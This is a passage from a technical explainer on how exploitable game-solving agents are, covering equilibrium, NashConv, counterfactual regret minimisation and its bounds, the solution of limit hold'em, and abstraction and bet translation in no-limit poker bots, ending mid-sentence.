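# How exploitable are game-solving AI agents when the opponent is adversarial or the game changes?

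## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to be exploitable?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses the moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. An agent is exploitable if some opponent can win more from it, on average, than that opponent could win from a perfect player. Its exploitability is the size of that difference in the worst case. An agent can therefore be highly exploitable even if it has beaten every human and program it has played, because an opponent it hasn't faced could still beat it.

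Exploitability is a standard measure in poker research. For about twenty years, poker researchers have built strong programs by approximating an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. Such a program has a worst-case guarantee that no opponent can win more than a stated amount from it. The best-known Go programs learned by playing against themselves and have no such guarantee. The strength of the poker guarantee depends on its exact wording, which requires some definitions.

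### Strategies and hidden information

The theory is simplest for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. Examples include chess, Go and two-player ("heads-up") poker. In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. In poker, each player holds private cards, so a player facing a raise cannot tell whether the raiser has two aces or a weak hand. An information set is the set of all game positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what the player has seen. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) points out that a player must therefore follow the same rule for choosing actions at every position in an information set.

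A strategy (many papers write "policy") is a rule that gives the probability of each legal action in every information set a player can face. It uses probabilities because opponents can exploit predictable play. A poker player who bets only with good cards, for example, reveals that their hand is strong whenever they bet. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021), which presents one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard, makes the same point with Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player who always chooses Rock loses to anyone who always chooses Paper.

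### The worst case as a number

When player 1 uses strategy $\sigma_1$ and player 2 uses $\sigma_2$, player 1 wins $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ on average and player 2 wins $u_2=-u_1$. A best response to $\sigma_1$ is a strategy for player 2 that wins the most against it, and so makes $u_1$ as small as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own.

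In a two-player zero-sum game the minimax theorem ties these notions to a single number $v$, the game value:

$$v=\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

In the first expression player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. In the second the roles are reversed. The two come out equal, so a player who may randomise gives up nothing by having to commit first. The exploitability of a strategy is how far it falls short of $v$ against a best response:

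$$\varepsilon(\sigma_1)=v-\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

The exploitability of $\sigma_1$ is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when $\sigma_1$ is an equilibrium strategy. Papers traditionally define exploitability only for two-player zero-sum games, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes before extending it to more players.

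The trouble with this formula is that in a large game nobody knows $v$. It need not be zero for each seat, either. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, proved that the dealer in that form of poker has a significant advantage, so even a perfect player loses money in the other seat. The way round is to take a strategy for each seat and add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. That sum is called NashConv. Since $u_1$ and $u_2$ cancel, it reduces to

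$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')$$

The first term equals $v+\varepsilon(\sigma_2)$ and the second $-v+\varepsilon(\sigma_1)$. Adding them cancels the unknown value $v$, leaving the sum of the two exploitabilities. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for game research, divides NashConv by the number of players to get what it calls exploitability. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same average. This matters when comparing papers, because in a two-player game NashConv is twice the exploitability for the same agent.

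### A worked example

Brown and colleagues use a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors called Rock-Paper-Scissors+, in which any win or loss involving Scissors counts double. The table shows the points won by the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. The equilibrium strategy is Rock 40%, Paper 40%, Scissors 20%. To check it, take each action the opponent might choose and work out what that action wins on average:

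- Rock loses 1 to Paper and wins 2 from Scissors: −0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.
- Paper wins 1 from Rock and loses 2 to Scissors: 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.
- Scissors loses 2 to Rock and wins 2 from Paper: −2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.

None of the opponent's actions wins anything on average, so no mixture of them does either, and the exploitability is 0. The proportions matter because an opponent's Rock breaks even only if the agent plays Paper twice as often as Scissors, and an opponent's Paper breaks even only if the agent plays Rock twice as often as Scissors.

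Moving ten percentage points from Paper to Rock gives 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors. Against this mixture, Rock averages −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 points per game, Paper averages 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and Scissors averages −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.1 points per game, the most an opponent can average against it. An opponent can achieve this simply by playing Rock every time. If both players use the strategy, NashConv is 0.2.

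Researchers measure poker winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g. Before each hand, the two players post forced bets, the big blind and a small blind of half the size, and they swap seats from hand to hand. An agent that folds every hand loses 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other, so it loses 750 mbb/g on average. An agent whose exploitability exceeds 750 mbb/g would therefore do better against its worst opponent by folding every hand. The *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, which accompany a poker program that played professionals in 2016, give 50 mbb/g as the least a professional should aim to win. Poker players usually count big blinds per 100 hands, and 10 mbb/g equals 1 of those. Some strategies are much more exploitable than always folding. For limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive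 Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reports an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/g for an agent that always calls and 3,698 for one that always raises.

### Why the guarantee already covers a trained opponent

If $\sigma_1^*$ is an equilibrium strategy, then

$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)\ge v\quad\text{for every }\sigma_2$$

The inequality holds for every opponent strategy $\sigma_2$, not only for those of typical opponents or opponents like those seen in training. Even an opponent that used a year of computing time to learn to beat this one agent is still playing some $\sigma_2$, so the inequality applies to it too. Schmid and colleagues similarly note that an equilibrium does not lose on average even to a player who is best-responding to it. The agent's designers could publish all its probabilities without harm, as long as the individual random draws stay hidden. Watching a million hands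 first would not help the opponent either, if the agent draws afresh from the same strategy in each hand, because what the opponent learns can only change which $\sigma_2$ it plays next.

The guarantee applies only to average results, so an equilibrium player can still lose any particular hand or run of hands. It also doesn't ensure a profit. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the 40/40/20 player breaks even on average against everybody, including a player who always chooses Rock. For an approximate equilibrium, the guarantee weakens by a known amount, and the 50/30/20 player loses at most 0.1 points per game on average. With three or more players, most of the guarantee is lost, because an equilibrium only prevents a player from gaining by changing strategy alone. Two opponents who change together may still hurt a third player.

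Machine-learning researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the conditions in which a system trained and those in which people use it. In games, this can be an opponent shift, meaning a new kind of opponent in the same game, or a game change, meaning a change in the game's rules, payoffs or card distribution. An exact equilibrium strategy keeps its guarantee under opponent shift alone but can lose it under game change, because both $u_1$ and $v$ in the inequality belong to one particular game. For example, an agent that has solved ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors plays each action with probability 1/3 and has an exploitability of 0. If the same agent plays Rock-Paper-Scissors+, an opponent who always chooses Rock wins −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 of a point per game on average.

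### How a real agent can still lose

Few agents use an exact equilibrium strategy for the game they are playing. For example, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the self-play algorithm behind many strong poker programs, approaches equilibrium gradually, so stopping it early leaves the strategy somewhat exploitable.

The game an agent solved may also differ from the game it plays. This happens when someone alters the payoffs, as above, but it also happened in poker research. Limit hold'em has about $9\times10^{17}$ game states, too many for the methods of 2011, so researchers usually solved a smaller, simplified game and used the solution in the real one. Low exploitability in the small game does not carry over to the real one. The distinction still matters for agents that learn their own model of a game. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents such an agent, reports NashConv for the true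 game rather than the learned model.

Search during play can add its own errors. A program that looks only part of the way ahead must estimate values at the points where it stops. Brown and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors+ to show that in games with hidden information, even correct equilibrium values at those points may not be enough to recover the right strategy.

Finally, an agent's training may not have guaranteed convergence to equilibrium in the first place. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to equilibrium. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, was not trained with one of these idealised forms, and the researchers trained opponents that beat it.

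### Why match results do not reveal it

These faults may not show up in an agent's record. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, Paper beats Rock by 1 point, Scissors beats Paper by 2, and Rock beats Scissors by 2. An agent that always plays Paper wins most of its games in a field made up mostly of agents that always play Rock, but its exploitability is 2, the highest the game allows. The equilibrium agent breaks even on average against every opponent in that field and has an exploitability of 0. If the worst case is what matters, ranking the two agents by their results puts them in the wrong order.

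Such cycles also occur among serious programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network (which estimates who is winning), a version with a policy network (which proposes moves), and Zen. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings, which summarise each player's strength in one number, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) lists poker among the games where such cycles often arise.

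Poker provides more direct evidence because we can compare agents' match results with their exploitability. Johanson and colleagues computed the exact exploitability of several entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top-ranked agent, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 mbb/g. Hyperborean, which lost to it by only 3 mbb/g, was exploitable for 135. PULPO was exploitable for 399 and won the event that rewarded total winnings against the field. In no-limit poker, where players choose their own bet sizes, the DeepStack supplement reports a wider gap between match results and exploitability. Two leading programs, Act1 and Slumbot, finished within 20 mbb/g of each other head to head, yet Act1 was 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable according to local best response (LBR), a search-based opponent that takes little compute.

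An agent that does well on average can still be highly exploitable. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) scored 43 programs on 1,000-round matches of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Phasenbott won an average of 232 points per match but lost 112 to its worst opponent in the pool. Shofar averaged only 152 but lost at most 17. Greenberg had the highest average, 288, and lost less than 4 to any opponent. These worst cases understate exploitability somewhat because they cover only opponents already in the pool. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately, the losses to the worst opponent in the pool were about three quarters of what the trained opponents won.

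Measuring an agent's exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to its strategy. In small games a computer can do this by searching the whole game tree. For limit hold'em, that search would have taken ten years at three billion states per second, but Johanson and colleagues reorganised the calculation to run in just over a day on 72 processors. No-limit hold'em, with around $10^{160}$ decision points, is still far too large for an exact calculation. Researchers can only establish a lower bound, since an agent's exploitability is at least as much as any opponent wins from it above the game value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that once one agent's strategy is fixed, finding a reply becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem, so researchers can train an opponent to exploit that agent. A win proves that the agent has a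 weakness, though a better opponent might still succeed where the trained one fails.

Timbers and colleagues caution that exploitability does not show how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training the exploiter needed, which would distinguish the two programs.

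## What does counterfactual regret minimisation guarantee?

In a two-player zero-sum game, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) produces a strategy whose exploitability approaches 0 as the algorithm runs longer. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the algorithm and proved this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). They also derived an upper limit on the strategy's exploitability after a given number of rounds of self-play. That limit is far too high to be useful for most games, so researchers measure the exploitability of the finished strategy instead.

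### Learning from regret

An agent's regret for an action is how much more it would have won by always choosing that action than it actually won. CFR uses a rule called regret matching, in which the agent tracks its regret for each action and plays only the actions with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. If no action has positive regret, it plays all of them with equal probability.

The table shows four iterations of regret matching in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the variant in which any result involving Scissors counts double. Two copies of the algorithm play each other, and because the game is symmetric, they always use the same strategy.

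| Iteration | Strategy used (Rock / Paper / Scissors) | Running regret afterwards (Rock / Paper / Scissors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 1/3 / −1/3 / 0 |
| 2 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1/3 / 2/3 / −2 |
| 3 | 33% / 67% / 0% | −1/3 / 1 / −4/3 |
| 4 | 0% / 100% / 0% | −4/3 / 1 / 2/3 |

In the first iteration, Rock would have won 1/3 of a point on average, Paper would have lost 1/3, and Scissors would have broken even. The agent itself broke even, so these numbers are its regrets for the three moves. Only Rock's regret is positive, so both copies of the agent play Rock in the second iteration. Against Rock, Paper would have won 1 point and Scissors would have lost 2, which moves the next strategy towards Paper.

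The strategy keeps swinging, and in the fourth iteration it plays Paper every time, which has an exploitability of 2. The average of the four strategies plays about 42% Rock, 50% Paper and 8% Scissors, and its exploitability is only 0.25. With more iterations, the average approaches the equilibrium of 40%, 40% and 20%.

### Regret in a game with many decisions

In poker, an agent could in principle apply regret matching by treating each complete plan for the game as a single action, but there are far too many plans. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, has over $10^{86}$ deterministic plans, according to Bowling and colleagues. CFR instead keeps a separate set of regrets at each information set, which requires a value for each action there.

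This is the counterfactual value. For player $i$ choosing action $a$ at information set $I$, it is

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a)$$

Here $h$ runs over the game positions in $I$. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $h$, assuming that player $i$ always chooses the actions that lead there. $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s average payoff after choosing $a$ at $h$, if both players then follow their current strategies.

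Kuhn poker, for example, uses a deck of three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in 1 chip, receives one card and may bet 1 more chip. Suppose the agent holds the Queen and passes, and the opponent bets. This opponent always bets with the King and bets half the time with the Jack. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6, so the weights are 1/6 for the King and 1/12 for the Jack. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so its counterfactual value is 2/12 − 2/6 = −1/6. Folding loses 1 chip either way, for a value of −1/12 − 1/6 = −1/4. If the agent's current strategy is to fold, its regret for not calling is 1/12.

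The calculation leaves out the probability that the agent itself passes with a Queen. If CFR included that probability, an agent that never passed would have zero regret at this information set and would never learn to call.

In each iteration, CFR works through the whole game, computes these values, updates the regrets and uses regret matching to produce the next strategies. It then averages the strategies over all iterations, weighting each iteration's strategy at an information set by the probability that the agent's own earlier choices under that strategy would have led there. Playing the average strategy is equivalent to picking one iteration at random before each hand and using its strategy throughout.

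### From low regret to low exploitability

Let $R_i^T$ be player $i$'s overall regret after $T$ iterations: the extra amount per iteration that the player would have won by using the best single strategy throughout. Switching to that strategy means changing what the player does at individual information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the overall regret is therefore at most the sum of the positive regrets at those information sets. Since regret matching limits each of them, the result is

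$$R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of information sets at which the player acts, and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions available at any of them. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations.

Low regret leads to low exploitability in a few lines. Write $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ for the average strategies, and $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_2$ for the average payoffs during self-play. Facing all of the opponent's past strategies in turn gives the same average result as facing the opponent's average strategy, so

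$$R_1^T=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\bar\sigma_2)-\bar u_1,\qquad R_2^T=\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2')-\bar u_2$$

In a zero-sum game $\bar u_1+\bar u_2=0$. Adding the two equations therefore gives

$$R_1^T+R_2^T=\mathrm{NashConv}(\bar\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2)$$

If both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors+ example, the largest running regret after four iterations is 1, so each player's regret per iteration is 1/4. The equation then gives a NashConv of 1/2 and an exploitability of 0.25 for each player, which matches the value above.

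The guarantee requires a game with two players whose payoffs sum to zero, because otherwise the self-play payoffs don't cancel. The game must also have perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. A player's own earlier choices then contribute the same probability to every position in an information set, so CFR can leave them out of the counterfactual value.

CFR must also cover the whole game, because the bound adds up regrets over every information set. Most early poker programs ran it on a simplified game, called an abstraction. The largest abstraction that Zinkevich and colleagues solved had about 57 million information sets, compared with $3.19\times10^{14}$ in limit hold'em. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than two weeks on four processors, the exploitability was 2.2 mbb/g, measured only within the abstraction.

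Finally, the agent must play the average strategy. The proof doesn't cover the latest strategy, which in the example above was to play Paper every time.

### How loose is the bound?

Leduc hold'em is small enough that we can compare the bound with a measurement. In the rules given in *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), the deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player pays 1 chip and receives a private card, and a shared card appears after the first of two betting rounds. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most one bet and one raise per round. A player can therefore lose at most 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 13 chips.

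Payoffs range from −13 to 13, so $\Delta_i=26$. The two players have 936 information sets between them and at most three actions at each. After a million iterations, the bounds for the two players add up to

$$\frac{26\times936\times\sqrt3}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx42$$

This is a limit on NashConv. Halving it gives a limit on exploitability of about 21 chips per hand, averaged over the two seats. Nobody can lose more than 13 chips in a hand, so the theorem gives no useful limit after a million iterations. Lowering the limit to 13 chips would take about 2.6 million iterations, and lowering it to a hundredth of a chip would take about 4.4 trillion.

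The actual strategy is much better than the bound guarantees. Caen and colleagues ran CFR for a million iterations and report an exploitability below $10^{-6}$, about one ten-millionth of the bound. The gap arises partly because the bound must hold for every game of a given size, including the least favourable. Zinkevich and colleagues say they can prove a significantly tighter bound for poker, which doesn't grow with the number of card groupings in the abstraction.

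The theorem therefore shows that CFR converges, but it provides little information about any particular strategy CFR produces. An exact best-response calculation provides more, and its result does not depend on which algorithm produced the strategy.

### The solution of limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is the largest poker game for which researchers have both computed a near-equilibrium strategy and measured its exploitability exactly. After merging situations that differ only in suit names, the game has $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets, about a thousand times more than any game of hidden information solved before it. Bowling and colleagues solved it with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR.

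The most important change in CFR+ is resetting negative running regrets to zero. In ordinary CFR, the agent doesn't retry an action with a large negative running regret until new positive regrets offset the whole deficit. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors+ example, Scissors has a running regret of −2 after the second iteration, and the agent doesn't play it again until the fifth. With only the reset added, the agent would play Scissors 44% of the time in the fourth iteration. CFR+ also updates the players alternately, gives later iterations more weight in the average, and visits the whole game in every iteration instead of sampling parts of it.

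*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proved that CFR+ converges at least as fast as the original $1/\sqrt T$ bound. In experiments on random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR took 510 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.001, while CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, but CFR failed to reach it within 10,000.

For limit hold'em, the regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes without compression. Bowling and colleagues compressed them to about 11 terabytes and divided the game into 110,565 parts across a cluster of 4,800 processor cores. The computation took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

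The evidence for Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g comes entirely from the best-response calculation. The bound that Tammelin and colleagues proved is far too loose to predict that number. With 1,579 iterations and $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets, it would allow a loss more than a trillion times the difference between the best and worst possible results of a hand. The bound also applies only to the average strategy, whereas Cepheus uses the latest one. The researchers computed an average as well, but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

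That calculation works backwards from the end of the game and finds, for each hand the opponent might hold, the action that wins the most against the strategy. Johanson and colleagues made it feasible by following only public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards. At each public event, the program computes the probability that the agent holds each possible private hand. It reuses these probabilities for all of the opponent's hands, up to 1,326, instead of looking up the agent's strategy again for each one. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength at the end of the game, rather than comparing every pair of hands, made that step 7.7 times faster. The program also merges equivalent suits and divides the remaining work among processors.

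Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". To solve a game weakly is to find a strategy that secures the game value from the start of the game. "Essentially" means that a human lifetime of play would be too short to show that the solution is inexact. They imagine an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold at the usual 95% confidence level is

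$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}}\approx0.001\ \text{big blinds}=1\ \text{mbb/g}$$

Cepheus is just below this threshold. The imaginary opponent would still expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over the 70 years. But luck typically changes the total by about 39,000, so the opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

The calculation also gives the game value to within 2 mbb/g. Against any opponent, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average as dealer and loses at most 89.7 mbb/g on average in the other seat. The value of the game to the dealer must lie between these numbers, and the gap between them is NashConv.

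Cepheus isn't designed to exploit weak opponents. A best response would win 441 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2009, an earlier competition program, but Cepheus wins only about 19. It wins more against people. Even the top fifth of visitors who played at least 500 hands against it online lost an average of 87 mbb/g.

### Replacing the tables with neural networks

CFR uses two tables to store regrets and an average strategy for every information set, which is impossible in the largest games. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the tables with two neural networks, one that estimates the running regrets and one that estimates the average strategy. In each iteration, the algorithm plays through a sample of the game and trains the networks on the results. The sampling and the networks' estimates both introduce errors that the original bound doesn't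 include.

Sampling error arises because the algorithm uses only some of the possible cards and actions in each iteration. The sampled values are correct on average, so more samples reduce the error. Researchers also often use sampling without neural networks. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* reports that sampled forms of CFR computed the initial strategies for the no-limit poker programs Libratus and Pluribus.

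Approximation error arises because a network's estimates can be wrong even when it has plenty of data. In a table, each information set has its own entries. A network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training it on some information sets can spoil its estimates for others. Suppose that every estimated counterfactual value is within $\delta$ of the true one. A regret is the difference between two such values, so it can be wrong by up to $2\delta$ per iteration. The bound then becomes roughly

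$$R_i^T\lesssim\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}+2\delta\,|\mathcal I_i|$$

Running the algorithm longer reduces only the first term. In Leduc hold'em, an error of a hundredth of a chip at every information set would add 9.4 chips to the upper bound on exploitability. Like the original bound, this is a worst case, and real errors may increase exploitability much less. The second network adds its own error because the agent plays that network's estimate of the average strategy.

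Results in small games are encouraging. In a version of Leduc with more than ten million game positions, Li and colleagues reached results comparable to those of CFR with tables. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed both kinds of error. Networks have difficulty learning counterfactual values because the values can differ by orders of magnitude between information sets. They differ this much because they include the probability that the opponent's choices lead to each information set. Xu and colleagues trained their networks on values without this probability and used an additional network to reduce the sampling noise. Their algorithm converged faster than other neural methods that learn only from sampled hands, and played better in a large poker game.

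### Three or more players

With three or more players, low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose two of a player's opponents both choose Heads in odd iterations and Tails in even ones. The player's regrets then come only from games in which the opponents match. But each opponent's average strategy is 50% Heads and 50% Tails, so when they play these averages independently, they differ half the time, which never happened during self-play.

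CFR still converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint pattern of play, possibly coordinated like the matching Heads and Tails, from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different strategy. Agents that choose their actions independently may be unable to reproduce it. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* reports that in three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, CFR did very well for several hundred iterations, but then its exploitability rose significantly. With six cards, CFR did better than the paper's new method throughout, so it can still work well without a guarantee.

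Finding an equilibrium by other means is difficult too. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because adding a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff brings the total to zero turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024, *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker*).

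Players who each compute an exact equilibrium may also choose different ones. Sonawane and Chheda give the example of the Lemonade Stand game, in which players choose places on a ring and try to be as far from one another as possible. With three players and a ring marked like a clock, one equilibrium puts players 1, 2 and 3 at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Another puts them at 8, 12 and 4. If player 1 follows the first arrangement and player 2 follows the second, both go to 12 o'clock and get the worst possible result, even though each used an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

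Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed for six-player no-limit hold'em, therefore had no equilibrium guarantee. They didn't try to compute a Nash equilibrium, and they judged the program by its results against strong players. It beat many top professionals, but those results don't establish an upper limit on how much a better opponent, or several opponents working together, could win from it.

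## Why were poker bots built on simplified games so exploitable?

CFR's guarantee covers only the game on which it runs, and in the mid-2010s the best no-limit hold'em bots ran it on an abstraction, a much smaller game than the one they played. Their strategies were close to equilibrium in the small game, but in the real game opponents could tell apart hands that the small game merged and could bet amounts that it left out. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four competition bots and found that each would lose less to its worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

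### Shrinking the game

*Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes three stages in building and using an abstraction. An algorithm produces the abstraction, a solver such as CFR finds an approximate equilibrium for it, and during play the agent matches each real situation to one in the abstraction and looks up what to do. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example of the reduction in size, in which a game with $10^{165}$ states is approximated by one with $10^{14}$.

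Card abstraction merges similar hands into groups, and the agent plays every hand in a group the same way. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, used a common method for limit hold'em. It scores each of the 1,326 starting hands and sorts them into, for example, five groups of about equal size. To calculate the score, the method squares the hand's strength, which is its chance of beating a random opposing hand, and averages the result over the cards still to come. This favours weak hands that might become strong. A hand certain to end at 50% strength scores 0.25, while a hand equally likely to end at 100% or 0% scores 0.5. When new shared cards appear, the method splits each group again in the same way. With five groups per split, the abstraction has 3.6 million information sets. With twelve, it has 119 million, which is still less than a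 millionth of the number in limit hold'em.

No-limit hold'em also needs betting abstraction, which limits the bet sizes the bot considers. In the 2015 match that Ganzfried describes, each player began every hand with 20,000 chips, and the first raise could be any whole number from 200 to 20,000. An abstraction typically keeps a few sizes, such as a bet equal to the pot and an all-in bet (all of a player's remaining chips). Every extra size adds a branch at each decision, so the simplified game grows exponentially. Because computer memory is limited, designers have to choose between telling more hands apart and allowing more bet sizes.

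### Translating an unexpected bet

If an opponent bets an amount that the abstraction doesn't contain, the agent has no strategy for replying, so it treats the bet as one of the nearest sizes in the abstraction. This step is called action translation. If the agent always rounded to the nearer size, its behaviour would change abruptly at a threshold, and an opponent could exploit this by betting just above or below it. Most leading teams came to use the pseudo-harmonic mapping, a randomised rule that Ganzfried and Sandholm introduced in 2013.

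Write $x$ for the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and $A$ and $B$ for the nearest available sizes below and above it. The agent treats the bet as $A$ with probability

$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise. Ganzfried gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, so that $x=0.2$. If the nearest sizes are a check ($A=0$) and a quarter of the pot ($B=0.25$), then

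$$f(0.2)=\frac{0.05\times1}{0.25\times1.2}=\frac16$$

The agent treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet the other five times.

The formula comes from solving simplified poker games. Suppose a player bluffs by betting $x$ into a pot of 1. The bluff wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses $x$ if the opponent calls, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability $1/(1+x)$. An agent that knows the right calling rates only for $A$ and $B$ can match the right rate for $x$ by choosing $f$ so that

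$$\frac{f}{1+A}+\frac{1-f}{1+B}=\frac1{1+x}$$

Solving for $f$ gives the pseudo-harmonic mapping. In the example, the agent always continues against a check and continues 80% of the time against a quarter-pot bet. The mixture continues $1/1.2$ of the time, or about 83.3%.

A mapping based only on distance does much worse. Suppose the available sizes are the pot and an all-in bet of 19 times the pot, and the opponent bets 10 times the pot. This bet is halfway between the two sizes, so the simple mapping treats it as each of them half the time and calls 27.5% of the time. The right rate is about 9%, so the opponent could profit by betting this amount only with strong hands. The pseudo-harmonic mapping treats the bet as all-in ten times out of eleven. Sandholm reports that it was less exploitable than earlier mappings in three small poker games.

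Even a good mapping leaves the agent with the wrong pot size. Claudico, which Ganzfried helped to develop, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2015 and lost about 92 mbb/g. In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had mapped the opponent's raise to a smaller one, so it followed a strategy that assumed it had put in only about 7,000, and it folded. Calling an all-in bet would have cost 10,000 chips to compete for a pot of 40,000, so Claudico needed only a 25% chance of winning. If it really had put in 7,000, calling would have cost 13,000 and required a 32.5% chance. Its actual chance against the opponent's pair of nines was about 33%.

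In another hand, the opponent's raise was slightly below the smallest raise in the abstraction. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating it as a call, and did so. It later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico assumed. According to Ganzfried, Polk considered this mismatch in pot size the program's biggest weakness. Some agents from the University of Alberta tried to correct the mismatch by betting enough to bring the pot back to a size in the abstraction, but that meant making a bet they would otherwise have avoided.

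### Why solving the small game guarantees so little

Translation errors are only part of the problem, because an abstraction also changes what counts as the worst case. Write $\Sigma_2$ for all of player 2's strategies in the real game and $\Sigma_2^\alpha$ for those available in the abstraction. The solver chooses player 1's strategy $\sigma_1$ to do as well as possible against the worst opponent in $\Sigma_2^\alpha$. Since $\Sigma_2$ includes every strategy in $\Sigma_2^\alpha$ and many others,

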